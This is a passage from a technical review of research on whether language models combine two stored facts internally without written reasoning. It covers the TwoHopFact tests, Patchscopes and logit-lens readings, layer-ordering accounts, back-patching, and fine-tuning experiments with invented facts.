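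The same analysis found a direct route from Dallas to Austin working alongside the two-step one, so a model may both combine facts and remember the answer for the same question. Many documents mention Dallas and Austin together, so SOCRATES would have excluded this question even though the model does combine the facts. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes. Their result shows that a production model can combine facts in this way, but not how often it does.

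Khandelwal and Pavlick looked at many more questions with a simpler method, which converts the vectors in the middle layers directly into words. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, most correct answers came with either a strong trace of the bridge or almost none. The English antonym nearly always appeared first when the model had to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, but the director almost never appeared when it had to give the birth year of a film's director. The method can miss a bridge that the model stores in some other form, although tests that altered the vectors supported the same division.

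The direct route may rely on a regularity across a whole task rather than memory of individual pairs. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the bridge tended to be missing on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the representation of the input brings it close to that of the answer. They estimated this vector from 100 examples and measured the fit on others, so it captures more than individual pairs. A model could use such a regularity for a film and a birth year that never appeared together in training. A search for co-occurring names would not flag that question, even though the model could answer it correctly without retrieving the director.

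## Which of the two steps improves with model size?

In the Llama 2 models, the first step improves with size. As the models grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters, Yang and colleagues saw stronger signs of the first lookup but not of the second. They suggested in February 2024 that this might indicate a fundamental limitation of current architectures or pretraining. Their evidence is too weak to show such a limitation, because their tests measure whether an internal signal moves in the expected direction, not whether the model answers correctly.

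### The TwoHopFact prompts

Yang and colleagues built a dataset called TwoHopFact from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It contains 45,595 two-hop prompts, each paired with a one-hop prompt that names the bridge entity. For "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the paired prompt is "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The prompts fall into 52 types, such as the birthplace of a novel's author or the founder of the company that developed a video game.

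The bridge entity is a novelist in 27% of the prompts and a video game developer in another 23%, so the averages depend heavily on these two groups. About 40% of the prompts ask for a country, which is easy to guess. Unlike SOCRATES, the dataset isn't filtered for shortcuts. One prompt asks for the country where the president of Somalia was born, and the answer is Somalia. Such prompts would inflate an accuracy score, but Yang and colleagues looked for the bridge entity's effect inside the model instead of counting correct answers.

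### Testing the first hop

If a model works out who sang "Superstition", Stevie Wonder's name should become easier to read from its internal vectors. Yang and colleagues measured this with an entity recall score. They took the vector at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and applied the conversion that the model normally uses only after its last layer to predict the next token. Researchers call this technique the logit lens. The score is:

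recall score at layer *l* = log softmax(LayerNorm(*x*ₗ) *W*), read at the first token of the bridge entity's name

Here *x*ₗ is the vector after layer *l*. LayerNorm rescales the vector, the matrix *W* turns it into one number for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those numbers into probabilities. The score is the log probability of the start of the name, taken to be "Stevie".

The substitution test compares this score between two prompts:

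1. Run the model on "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and record the score for "Stevie" at a given layer.
2. Change the song to "Thriller", which Michael Jackson sang, and record the score for "Stevie" again at the same layer.
3. Count a success if the score is higher with "Superstition".

In an invented example, "Stevie" has a probability of 0.2% when the song is "Superstition" and 0.05% when it is "Thriller". That counts as a success, even though "Stevie" is an unlikely next token in both cases. A model whose scores were unrelated to the song would succeed about half the time.

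Changing the song is called entity substitution. A model could pass this test just because the title "Superstition" makes it recall Stevie Wonder, whatever the prompt asks about the song. Yang and colleagues therefore also used relation substitution, which keeps the title and changes the relation, for example from "the singer of 'Superstition'" to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". To pass this second test, a model must respond to the word "singer" as well as to the title.

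### Testing the second hop

If the model uses its internal representation of Stevie Wonder to find his mother, strengthening that representation should bring its answer closer to the one it gives when the prompt names him. Yang and colleagues measured closeness with a consistency score. Let *p*₁ be the model's probabilities for the next token after the one-hop prompt, and *p*₂ its probabilities after the two-hop prompt. Then:

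consistency score = −½ *H*(*p*₂, *p*₁) − ½ *H*(*p*₁, *p*₂)

where *H*(*Q*, *P*) = −Σ *P*ᵢ log *Q*ᵢ

*H* is the cross-entropy, which is large when *Q* assigns low probability to tokens that are likely under *P*. Averaging the two directions treats both prompts equally. A higher score, closer to zero, means more similar predictions.

The gradient test works as follows for the same prompt:

1. Run "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" and record *p*₁.
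2. Run "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and stop at layer *l*, at the last token of the song's description.
3. Calculate the direction in which a small change to the vector would raise the recall score for "Stevie" fastest. This direction is the gradient of the recall score.
4. Move the vector slightly in that direction, run the remaining layers and calculate the consistency score. Count a success if it rises.

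Step 4 replaces *x*ₗ with *x*ₗ + α∇RecallScore(*x*ₗ). The test succeeds if the derivative of the consistency score with respect to α is positive at α = 0, so it covers only an arbitrarily small change to *x*ₗ.

Suppose for simplicity that only two next tokens are possible, "Lula" and one wrong name. After the one-hop prompt, the model gives "Lula" a probability of 60%. After the two-hop prompt, it gives "Lula" 10%, and a push towards "Stevie" raises this to 20%. The consistency score rises from −1.15 to −0.95, which counts as a success, although the model's most likely answer is still the wrong name.

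Yang and colleagues did not score whether the answer was correct, because a model that doesn't know the name of Stevie Wonder's mother can still carry out the second hop, in the sense that it gives the same wrong name in response to both prompts. An accuracy test would mark both answers wrong and would not detect the second hop.

They also checked both scores on the 7-billion-parameter model. In most middle and later layers, raising the recall score made the model more likely to write the singer's name when the prompt ended with a comma after the song title. The consistency score was much lower for the plain two-hop prompt than for prompts that first stated who the singer was. Both results are expected if the scores roughly track recall and use of the bridge entity.

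### The results by size

Yang and colleagues ran the tests at every layer and reported the highest success rate for each model:

| | Chance | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, entity substitution | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| First hop, relation substitution | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Second hop | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Both hops, entity substitution | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
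| Both hops, relation substitution | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the first hop comes between 13 and 70 billion parameters. The gain is largest for relation substitution, which rises by 12 points. The second hop stays well above chance at every size, and a model with random weights scored about 0.5, as expected. The models therefore show some use of the bridge entity, but the largest model shows no more than the smallest.

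With so many prompts, sampling error is only about 0.002, so the drop in the second hop from 0.65 to 0.61 is probably not noise from the choice of prompts. But the drop is too small to establish a decline with size. Yang and colleagues also ran the 70-billion-parameter model at half precision, which stores each number with fewer bits, and the two smaller models at full precision, so rounding differences could have slightly affected the gradients.

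The last two rows count the prompts that pass both tests at the same layer. Chance is 0.25, since each test has a 0.5 chance of passing at random. The results are clearly higher, but much of the excess follows from each hop being above chance on its own. Multiplying the separate peaks for entity substitution gives 0.45, 0.47 and 0.48, close to the observed 0.46, 0.43 and 0.45. This comparison is rough because the separate peaks occur at different layers, but it gives little sign that prompts which pass the first test are more likely to pass the second. We would expect that link if the two tests measured successive steps of a single process.

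### Differences between types of prompt

The averages hide large differences between the 52 types. Yang and colleagues counted the types with strong evidence, setting the bar at a success rate of 0.8 for a single hop and 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) for both hops together:

| Types with strong evidence, out of 52 | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, entity substitution | 18 | 25 | 34 |
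| First hop, relation substitution | 21 | 27 | 38 |
| Second hop | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Both hops, entity substitution | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Both hops, relation substitution | 3 | 3 | 9 |

According to the paper's summary, the models use the two-step route in more than 80% of cases for up to 23% of types. That 23% corresponds to the 12 types in the table, but those types had to pass both tests together in only 64% of cases.

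Prompts that identify a country by its national anthem and ask for its president did well on both hops. Across the three sizes, their success rates were 0.97, 0.92 and 1.0 on the first hop with entity substitution, and 0.84, 0.89 and 0.82 on the second. Prompts that identify a country by its capital and ask for its anthem also did well on the joint test. The bridge is a country in both types, which fits the SOCRATES results.

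The counts for individual types are less reliable than the averages. The anthem-to-president type has only 38 prompts, and some types have just over 30, where sampling error alone is close to 0.1. Taking the best layer also favours the 70-billion-parameter model, because it has 80 layers to choose from and the smallest model has 32. This advantage could explain part of the rise from 18 types to 34 on the first hop. The largest model had the same advantage on the second hop, which makes the fall from 10 types to 5 there more notable.

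### What the asymmetry can and can't establish

Three models from one family are weak evidence of a trend. The largest has ten times as many parameters as the smallest and two and a half times as many layers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of storage from that of depth. Another family, trained on different text, might behave differently.

Better knowledge could explain why first-hop results improve with model size. These results include prompts whose first fact a small model may never have learned, such as who wrote an obscure novel. A larger model has learned more of these facts, so its recall score should respond correctly more often even if it is no better at reasoning.

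With entity substitution, all three models reach their highest first-hop rate at the last layer, where the recall score is the probability that the model would write "Stevie" immediately after the song title. No layers remain at that position to look up his mother. Larger models are generally better at predicting the next token, so part of the six-point rise may reflect better prediction of what follows the title. With relation substitution, the rate peaks before the last layer in all three models, so the larger rise there is better evidence that recall inside the model improves.

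Another difficulty is that some of the relation substitutions contain negations, such as "the country where X is not the president", so a model that overlooks "not" will tend to fail. Larger models may pass more often partly because they handle negation better.

Larger models could be better at using the bridge entity for the second hop even though the measured result is flat. The gradient test measures what happens when recall increases slightly. If a large model already represents Stevie Wonder clearly and uses him to find "Lula", a further increase may not help, or may even disturb the answer, so the success rate could stay flat or fall. Yang and colleagues don't report evidence that this happened, but their test can't distinguish it from a second hop that has stopped improving.

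Missing knowledge of the second fact doesn't explain the flat trend. On the 17,231 prompts for which all three models completed the one-hop version correctly, the second-hop rates were 0.64, 0.65 and 0.62, almost the same as before. The trend doesn't depend on the choice of consistency score either. With the probability of the correct answer used instead, the rates were 0.60, 0.62 and 0.59. But this replacement test still counts a tiny increase in the right answer's probability as a success, so it doesn't show how often the models answer two-hop prompts correctly.

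Yang and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They examine one route through the model, follow changes at a single layer at a time and do not measure two-hop reasoning from start to finish. The model may spread the work over several layers or retrieve the same information in another way, so they say their figures may be a lower bound on its ability. They note that Wikidata contains errors, that the first token of a name only approximates the whole name, and that the logit lens can misread earlier layers. They consider this last problem minor because they compare scores within the same model and don't need the early predictions to be accurate.

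A lower bound is weak evidence about scaling. If larger models rely more on routes the test misses, their total ability can grow while the measured part stays the same. The 2024 result shows that one sign of the second hop did not strengthen with size in Llama 2. It doesn't show whether the second hop itself improved, and it can't by itself explain why the compositionality gap stayed flat in GPT-3.

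### Repeats on newer models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, reused TwoHopFact and both scores to study quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. They applied the scores to compare compressed models with the originals, not small models with large ones. However, they also report accuracy for two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

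| Correct answers on TwoHopFact | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| First fact alone | 25.0% | 35.2% |
| Second fact alone, bridge entity named | 39.1% | 40.5% |
| Two-hop prompt | 20.6% | 24.7% |

On this dataset, doubling the size of the model added many more first facts than second facts, with gains of 10 points and one point. This supports the worry about better knowledge, but it is not the same asymmetry as before, because the prompt in the second row names Stevie Wonder. That row tests whether the model knows who his mother is, not whether it can find her when the singer is unstated.

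Even that pattern may be specific to TwoHopFact. On a separate test of single facts, Wang and colleagues found that knowledge of people's mothers rose from 39% to 59% between the same two models. A larger Qwen model can therefore know many more facts of the kind TwoHopFact uses for its second hop.

The smaller model's two-hop accuracy of 20.6% is also suspiciously high. If its recall of the first fact were independent of its recall of the second, it would recall both for only about 10% of the prompts (0.250 × 0.391). Some of the difference probably comes from famous entities for which the model recalls both facts, and some from shortcuts or lucky guesses at countries.

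Wang and colleagues also tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The original model answered 4.5% of the two-hop prompts in TwoHopFact correctly, and a compressed copy answered 20.9%. On the separate test of single facts, the original did better than the copy, as one would expect. Its low score on TwoHopFact therefore probably reflects a problem with the test rather than a weakness of the model.

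Results from compressed models also suggest that the first hop varies more than the second. Compression reduced accuracy on the first fact by up to 30% in relative terms, but on the second by only about 4% on average. Losses on two-hop prompts closely followed losses on the first fact, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Whether these models still answer a two-hop prompt correctly after compression therefore seems to depend mostly on whether they can still identify the bridge entity. Compression does less to change the knowledge needed for the second lookup, but that lookup may still work poorly.

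Repeating the original experiment on larger models takes a lot of memory and computing power. Wang and colleagues stopped at 14 billion parameters because their gradient calculations needed more memory than they had, and Liu and colleagues left out models of around 70 billion parameters for lack of computing power. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) included the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and five smaller models, but it read their internal vectors with Patchscopes instead of the logit lens. It found that models identify the bridge entity in the early layers, and it describes Patchscopes as better suited to this task than methods that convert vectors directly into vocabulary tokens. The recall score relies on such a method, so it may miss a bridge entity that the model has already found. The score could therefore rise with model size because larger models represent the entity's name in a more readable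 form, not because they find the entity more often.

Tests that check only final answers can cover much larger models, but they don't measure the two hops separately. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested recent open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with written reasoning switched off. They excluded questions if the model didn't know every single fact involved, and removed chains whose first entity and answer were directly linked in Wikidata. The models correctly answered 37% to 64% of the remaining two-hop questions from memory. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 decoy chains, they answered all the two-hop questions correctly.

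The models can therefore follow two steps without writing anything down, but they have difficulty doing so with facts stored in their weights. They could be failing to identify the bridge entity, identifying it in a form that the second lookup can't use, or both. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports higher two-hop scores for newer models but doesn't show which of the two steps accounts for the improvement.

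## Where in the model's layers does each step happen?

The best-known account is that a model finds the bridge entity in its early layers and looks up the second fact in later layers, which may not hold it. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues proposed this in *Hopping Too Late*, after tracing both entities through six open models. For the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the account has three stages:

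- In the early layers, the vector at "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon.
- In the middle layers, attention carries information about Lennon to the last token, "is".
- In the later layers, the model looks up Lennon's wife at the last token, and the answer, Yoko Ono, appears there.

The third stage fails if the later layers lack the fact about the marriage, which is the ordering problem that writing "John Lennon" removes.

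### How Patchscopes reads a hidden state

A hidden state is the vector for one token partway through the layers. To find out what it represents, Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues introduced in *Patchscopes* (2024). It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the two-hop prompt and record the vector at one token after one layer.
2. Run the model on a second prompt, which lists names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ends with the placeholder "x".
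3. Replace the vector at "x" with the recorded one and let the model continue writing.

If the model now describes John Lennon, the recorded vector held enough information to identify him. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a similar prompt to follow the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" through Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model. Vectors from the first two layers produced a description of Wales, those from the fourth and fifth produced a royal title, and the vector from the sixth was the first to produce a description of Diana herself.

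The logit lens is a special case of Patchscopes that copies the vector to the last layer. Patchscopes can also copy it to an earlier layer, so it can detect entities the logit lens misses.

However, the layers that run after the copy can add information. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that a successful reading doesn't prove the vector stored everything in the description. For example, a vector that represents only Lennon could lead the model to write about Yoko Ono, even if the model never identified her in the original run.

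### The evidence from six models

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-hop prompts from Wikidata. For each model, they removed prompts that it still completed correctly without the first entity ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). They then compared 172 to 656 correct answers per model with 202 to 595 failures in which the model knew both single facts.

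The table gives the average layers at which Patchscopes first detected the bridge entity, at the end of the first entity's name, and the answer, at the last token of the prompt.

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge, correct answers | Bridge, failures | Answer, correct answers | Answer, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
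| Llama 3, 8 billion (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Pythia, 12 billion (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

In every model, the bridge entity appears in an earlier layer than the answer on average. Averaged over the six models, Patchscopes detected the bridge almost as often in failures (55%) as in correct cases (60%), but it detected the answer in only 48% of failures, compared with 77% of correct cases. So most of these failures seem to happen after the first lookup.

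The evidence that failures come from a *late* first lookup is weaker. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later when the model failed, but in Llama 2 the differences were at most 0.3 layers. These averages also leave out all cases where Patchscopes never found the bridge.

To test the middle stage, Biran and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the end of the first entity's name, seven layers at a time. They also looked for the bridge entity at the last token. At least one of their methods detected information moving between the two positions in 71% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it answered correctly.

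In five of the six models, this movement began earlier in failures than in correct answers. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, it began around layer 20, well before the bridge became readable at layer 29, so the model might be passing on information that isn't ready. But the difference could also come from the counting rule. For correct answers, blocking attention counted as having an effect only if the model lost the right answer, whereas for failures any change in the text counted.

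In three of the four Llama models, the answer became readable at the last token before the bridge entity did, on average. This order fits the three stages poorly and suggests that the last token may receive something close to the answer, instead of receiving Lennon and then looking up his wife.

### Back-patching

If later layers lack the second fact, sending the bridge entity back to earlier layers should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They recorded a vector after a later layer, ran the same prompt again and inserted the vector at the same token in an earlier layer. The layers in between then processed it a second time.

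For 32% to 66% of failures, depending on the model and the token, back-patching produced the right answer with at least one combination of layers. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, back-patching the last token worked best when it moved a vector from an upper layer to a low one, as expected from the account.

These figures are upper limits on what any single combination could repair. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. With so many attempts, some will produce the right answer by luck, especially if the answer is a common one. The larger number of attempts may also explain why back-patching the last token repaired 58% of failures in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 but only 47% in the 8-billion-parameter version. Biran and colleagues don't propose back-patching as a practical method, because nobody knows in advance which pair will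 work, and they expect written reasoning to be far more effective.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues had earlier repaired failures with a related method. For example, they took Vicuna's vector for "the company that created Visual Basic" and inserted it into the prompt "The current CEO of". On 46 questions for which the model knew both facts, correct answers rose from 9 to 23, again counting a question as correct if any pair of layers worked. Someone has to split each question into two parts by hand, which *Auto-Patching* (2025) describes as a practical limitation.

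### Competition from the bridge entity

A model may also fail by giving the bridge entity as its answer. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) studied this with prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". Word order matters because each token can draw only on the tokens before it. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine", the model has read both relations by the time it reaches "Imagine". In the Mozart prompt, it reaches "mother" before "spouse", so the vector at "mother" is the same as in "Mozart's mother is". In the upper layers, that vector is already shifting toward the output "Maria", the name of Mozart's mother.

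Yu and colleagues took 568 prompts in which all three entities were people and compared how the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 ranked three names:

- It ranked the correct answer, Leopold in this example, highest in 52.3% of cases.
- It ranked the bridge entity, Maria, highest in 42.4%.
- It ranked Mozart's own spouse, Constanze, highest in 5.3%.

They then traced the cause with a method they call logit flow. A neuron here is one small component of an attention part or an MLP, and its score is the amount by which it raises the log probability of the model's prediction:

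importance of *v* = log *p*(*s* | *h* + *v*) − log *p*(*s* | *h*)

Here *s* is the predicted token, *h* is the vector entering the layer, and *v* is the neuron's contribution. Adding up the scores by layer and token maps where the prediction comes from. A second map shows which earlier neurons activated the important ones.

For single facts, layers 7 to 20 mostly added general information about the entity, and layers 20 to 31 used the relation to select the answer. When the model wrongly preferred "Maria", the last token drew heavily on the vector at "mother" around layer 28. The few remaining layers raised the probability of "Leopold", but they raised "Maria" more. Yu and colleagues regard this as partial support for the "too late" account. They think the later layers still hold some of the second fact, but its effect is too weak to raise the correct answer above the bridge entity.

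Two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. However, prompts about three people make it unusually easy for a model to output the bridge instead of the answer, because both are people. If the bridge is a country and the answer is a calling code, the bridge is the wrong kind of output and should compete less with the answer. Logit flow also scores each neuron separately, so it may miss neurons that matter only in combination.

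Yu and colleagues' remedy, called back attention, lets an early layer use vectors from later layers. The model runs once as usual, then again with an added attention component that draws on the upper layers of the first run. The first version of *Back Attention* reports results for four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the component added at layer 6, their accuracy on two-hop prompts rose from 6.5–11.5% to 37.0–47.8%.

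Some of that gain may come from training on the task, since the new component needed training and the comparison is with the original models. But in one worked example, the Mozart prompt, the component copied information from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" into layer 6 at the last token, which fits the proposed mechanism.

### Do the steps follow the order of the layers?

All of these explanations assume that the model finds the bridge before the answer. Liu and colleagues challenged this with their Patchscopes readings on MQuAKE, in which the final answer often became readable before the first bridge entity. They call this layer-order inversion and counted how often it happened in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The table covers correctly answered questions for which they could read both entities:

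| | Questions | Bridge first | Same layer | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 258 | 57% | 5% | 37% |
| Three hops | 185 | 41% | 13% | 46% |
| Four hops | 116 | 20% | 10% | 70% |

If the two readings were unrelated noise, each entity would come first about equally often. The three-hop results are close to that, so only the four-hop results clearly favour the answer.

Noise is a serious concern in this experiment because vectors from early layers can make the model write about common entities, such as countries and cities, that may match the answer by accident. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of outputs least similar to the question. On four-hop questions, this filter almost closed the average gap, leaving the answer at layer 5.8 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.9. In the other model, GPT-J, the bridge appeared before the answer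 on average even at four hops, at layer 5.4 compared with 9.5. That result is based on at most 42 questions, because GPT-J answered so few correctly.

Liu and colleagues explain inversion by proposing that models recall many related entities at once in the early layers, including some from later in the chain, and that attention in the deeper layers then picks out the one that fits the question. To test whether early recall affects the answer, they replaced individual activations with ones from a run with noise added to the first entity. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations at the last few tokens harmed the answer more than replacing them at the first entity's name, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In the stronger Llama 3, the first entity's name mattered much more.

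Under this theory, inserting a vector from a late layer into an early one (back-patching) may strengthen the early recall of the answer, instead of giving the model more layers for a second lookup. Both theories predict that back-patching will repair some failures, so its success isn't evidence for one over the other.

Many correct four-hop answers on MQuAKE are probably shortcuts, so the inversion results are weak evidence against ordered lookups on questions that actually require combining facts. Biran and colleagues removed likely shortcuts and found the usual order on average in every model. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the same model can use both routes, depending on the task. Ordered lookup remains the better description when the bridge does appear.

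### What the later layers learn to do

The "too late" account leaves open why later layers would lack a fact that the model knows. Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation from an eight-layer transformer that they trained from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. The training data included all the single facts and 273,600 two-hop questions. However, the researchers kept 5% of the facts out of those questions, so the model saw them only on their own. They then tested new two-hop questions:

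| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | about 100% |
| Seen only on its own | Used in two-hop training | over 80% |
| Used in two-hop training | Seen only on its own | almost 0% |
| Seen only on its own | Seen only on its own | almost 0% |

The model can therefore use a fact it has seen only on its own as the first step, but not as the second.

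The bridge entity was not the problem, since it was readable by layer 5 and the second lookup began at layer 6. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the bridge's vector with one for the same entity taken from a different fact. As training went on, the answer increasingly stayed correct after this replacement, so the model had learned a consistent representation of the entity.

The difficulty arose because layers 6 to 8 had not learned to look up the facts used in single-fact questions. The lower layers find the answers to these questions, and the upper layers only convert them into output tokens. Blocking the upper layers' attention to the entity had little effect on single-fact questions, but blocking their attention to the bridge on two-hop questions reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

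Zhang and colleagues then trained only layers 6 to 8 on the held-out facts, presenting the entities and relations as internal vectors instead of input tokens. This substantially improved accuracy on the questions the model had failed, although it had still never seen a two-hop question that used those facts. This is stronger evidence about the cause of the failure than a reading from Patchscopes or the logit lens, because the researchers changed the upper layers and the failure shrank. A looped model, which reuses its lower layers for the second lookup, also did much better.

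An eight-layer model trained on artificial facts may still differ from a large language model. Each fact eligible for two-hop training came with about seven two-hop questions, while real text combines some facts often and others never. The logit lens may also have missed the bridge before layer 5 if the model stored it in a form unlike an output token. It is also hard to check whether a production model was trained to use a particular fact as a second step.

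### Why a larger model may not improve at the second hop

The explanation from training best accounts for a second hop that doesn't improve with size. If the upper layers learn to look up facts only from training text that requires it, adding parameters or layers without changing the text gives them no new examples to learn from. A larger model still stores more single facts, so the first hop can keep improving.

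A simple shortage of layers fits the evidence less well. In correct answers, the bridge appeared 28% of the way through the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 34% of the way through the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model took three times as many layers to find it but still had about 53 left, compared with 23 in the smaller one. In Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter model found the bridge slightly earlier than the 7-billion-parameter one and had about nine more layers left afterwards, but the two had almost the same success rate in Yang and colleagues' test of the second hop. Success seems to depend on whether the remaining layers can look up the second fact, not on how many there are.

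Competition from the bridge entity could add to the problem, because a larger model that recalls "Maria" more strongly may also be more likely to output "Maria", which would cancel some of the benefit of a better first hop. But Yu and colleagues only tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, so they have no evidence that this competition grows with size. Liu and colleagues tested their theory on two fairly small models, and no clear prediction about size follows from it.

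The most direct support comes from *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. In its experiments with invented people, success depended on the pretraining text, and the gap persisted at every model size. That study did not examine individual layers. Zhang and colleagues did, but they compared sizes only for looped models. No experiment has yet compared the upper layers of ordinary models of different sizes trained on the same text.

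## Can models combine facts they were taught separately?

Models can sometimes combine a newly taught fact with one they already knew, but they usually fail when both facts are new. Experiments with invented facts rule out memorised answers. The best known are by Balesni and colleagues, who first posted them in November 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse* and softened their conclusion a year later.

### Two invented facts

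Balesni and colleagues made up 693 chains of three entities. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question asks where Russ's spouse was born. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) four existing models on this material: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

For 450 chains, the training data included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, so the models had a chance to learn to combine facts. For the other 243 chains, it included only the single facts, in separate documents and in 30 different wordings. The test used two-hop questions about these 243 chains.

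Without writing out their steps, all four models scored at chance on the two-hop questions. Llama 3 8B scored 0%, although it answered the single-fact questions perfectly and was highly accurate on the two-hop questions when it could write out its steps.

Accuracy alone could miss a weak tendency towards the right answer. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss, which falls as a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. For Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the loss on the correct cities was almost the same as on cities shuffled at random between questions, so there was no sign that the models favoured the right city.

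Without written steps, GPT-4o did no better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama. This is weak evidence about size, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's parameter count and OpenAI's fine-tuning service may not teach new facts well. With written steps, GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini, which Balesni and colleagues found odd.

Llama 3 8B scored above chance without written steps when both facts appeared in the same training document, but it may just have learned to associate Russ with a city mentioned nearby. When Balesni and colleagues placed facts about three other chains between the two relevant ones, accuracy fell to about 5%, and with ten other chains it fell to chance. A document with three extra chains contains four cities, so a model that linked Russ to one of them at random would score 25%, which makes a score of 5% poor evidence of two-hop reasoning. Results also varied between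 training runs, and a later rerun with a different random seed reached about 25%.

Llama 3 8B also scored above chance when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with ten other chains. In that case the model doesn't need to retrieve anything from its weights, because attention can access both facts directly.

### Attempts to repair the failure

The model might have failed because it stored the facts in the wrong order across its layers. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training only layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces. They then trained all the layers on two-hop questions, but the model still failed to combine the facts.

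They also tried to make the model represent the bridge entity. Ordinary training rewards only the final answer, which a model can memorise, so they added a second target:

total loss = ordinary loss + *c* × bridge loss

The bridge loss is low when the tenth layer's output vector at the end of the bridge's description resembles or predicts "Hay". The constant *c* sets the weight of this loss. The model learned to represent the bridge for the training questions but not for new ones, and two-hop accuracy did not improve. The model had probably memorised which name to represent for each question. The bridge loss also did not reward using "Hay" to look up a city, as Balesni and colleagues acknowledge.

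### One invented fact and one natural fact

*The Two-Hop Curse* presented the failure as a possible fundamental limitation of language models. Balesni and colleagues later added a notice that contradictory evidence called for a more nuanced reading. The revised version, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, reports that models can combine an invented first fact with a natural second one. Accuracy without written steps averaged about 20% and varied widely with the type of entity. Balesni and colleagues now conclude that models can do latent two-hop reasoning, but unreliably, and that artificial experiments can understate this ability while shortcuts can overstate it.

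Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, found that the new fact can take either position. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers, on facts such as these:

- John Doe lives in Tokyo. The model could then say that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese, using the new fact as the first hop.
- John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo. The model could then name the mayor of the city that contains a certain temple, using the new fact as the second hop.

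The researchers ranked a fixed set of possible answers by the probability the model gave them. A rank of 0 means that the correct answer came first, and the model's average rank before it learned the facts was about 9. They also repeated the training on only some of the layers:

| Layers trained | Average rank, new fact as first hop | Average rank, new fact as second hop |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
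| First 24 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| Last 8 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

The model recalled the individual facts perfectly in every row. Facts stored in the early layers were useful for the first hop, and facts stored in the last eight layers were useful for the second.

This may explain why the layer repair failed. Balesni and colleagues put the birthplaces in layers 12 to 24 of a model that also has 32 layers. In OLMo-7B, storing a fact there would mostly have prepared it for the first hop. The two models may organise facts differently, so this is only a guess.

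Feng and colleagues tested whether models ranked the right answer near the top of a short list, which is easier than producing the answer, as Balesni and colleagues required. They also found the effect only at certain learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the weights, and reported results for the rates that worked most reliably.

### Very long training

Much longer training can teach a model to combine invented facts, but only facts that its training data has already used in other combinations. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) used an eight-layer transformer, 40,000 invented facts and about seven two-hop questions per fact, with 5% of the facts appearing only on their own. The later experiment by Zhang and colleagues used much the same set-up.

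The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it had answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions correctly, even when their facts had appeared in other combinations. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered almost all questions of that kind correctly. Researchers call this delayed shift from memorising to a general solution "grokking". Accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps on questions whose facts had only appeared alone.

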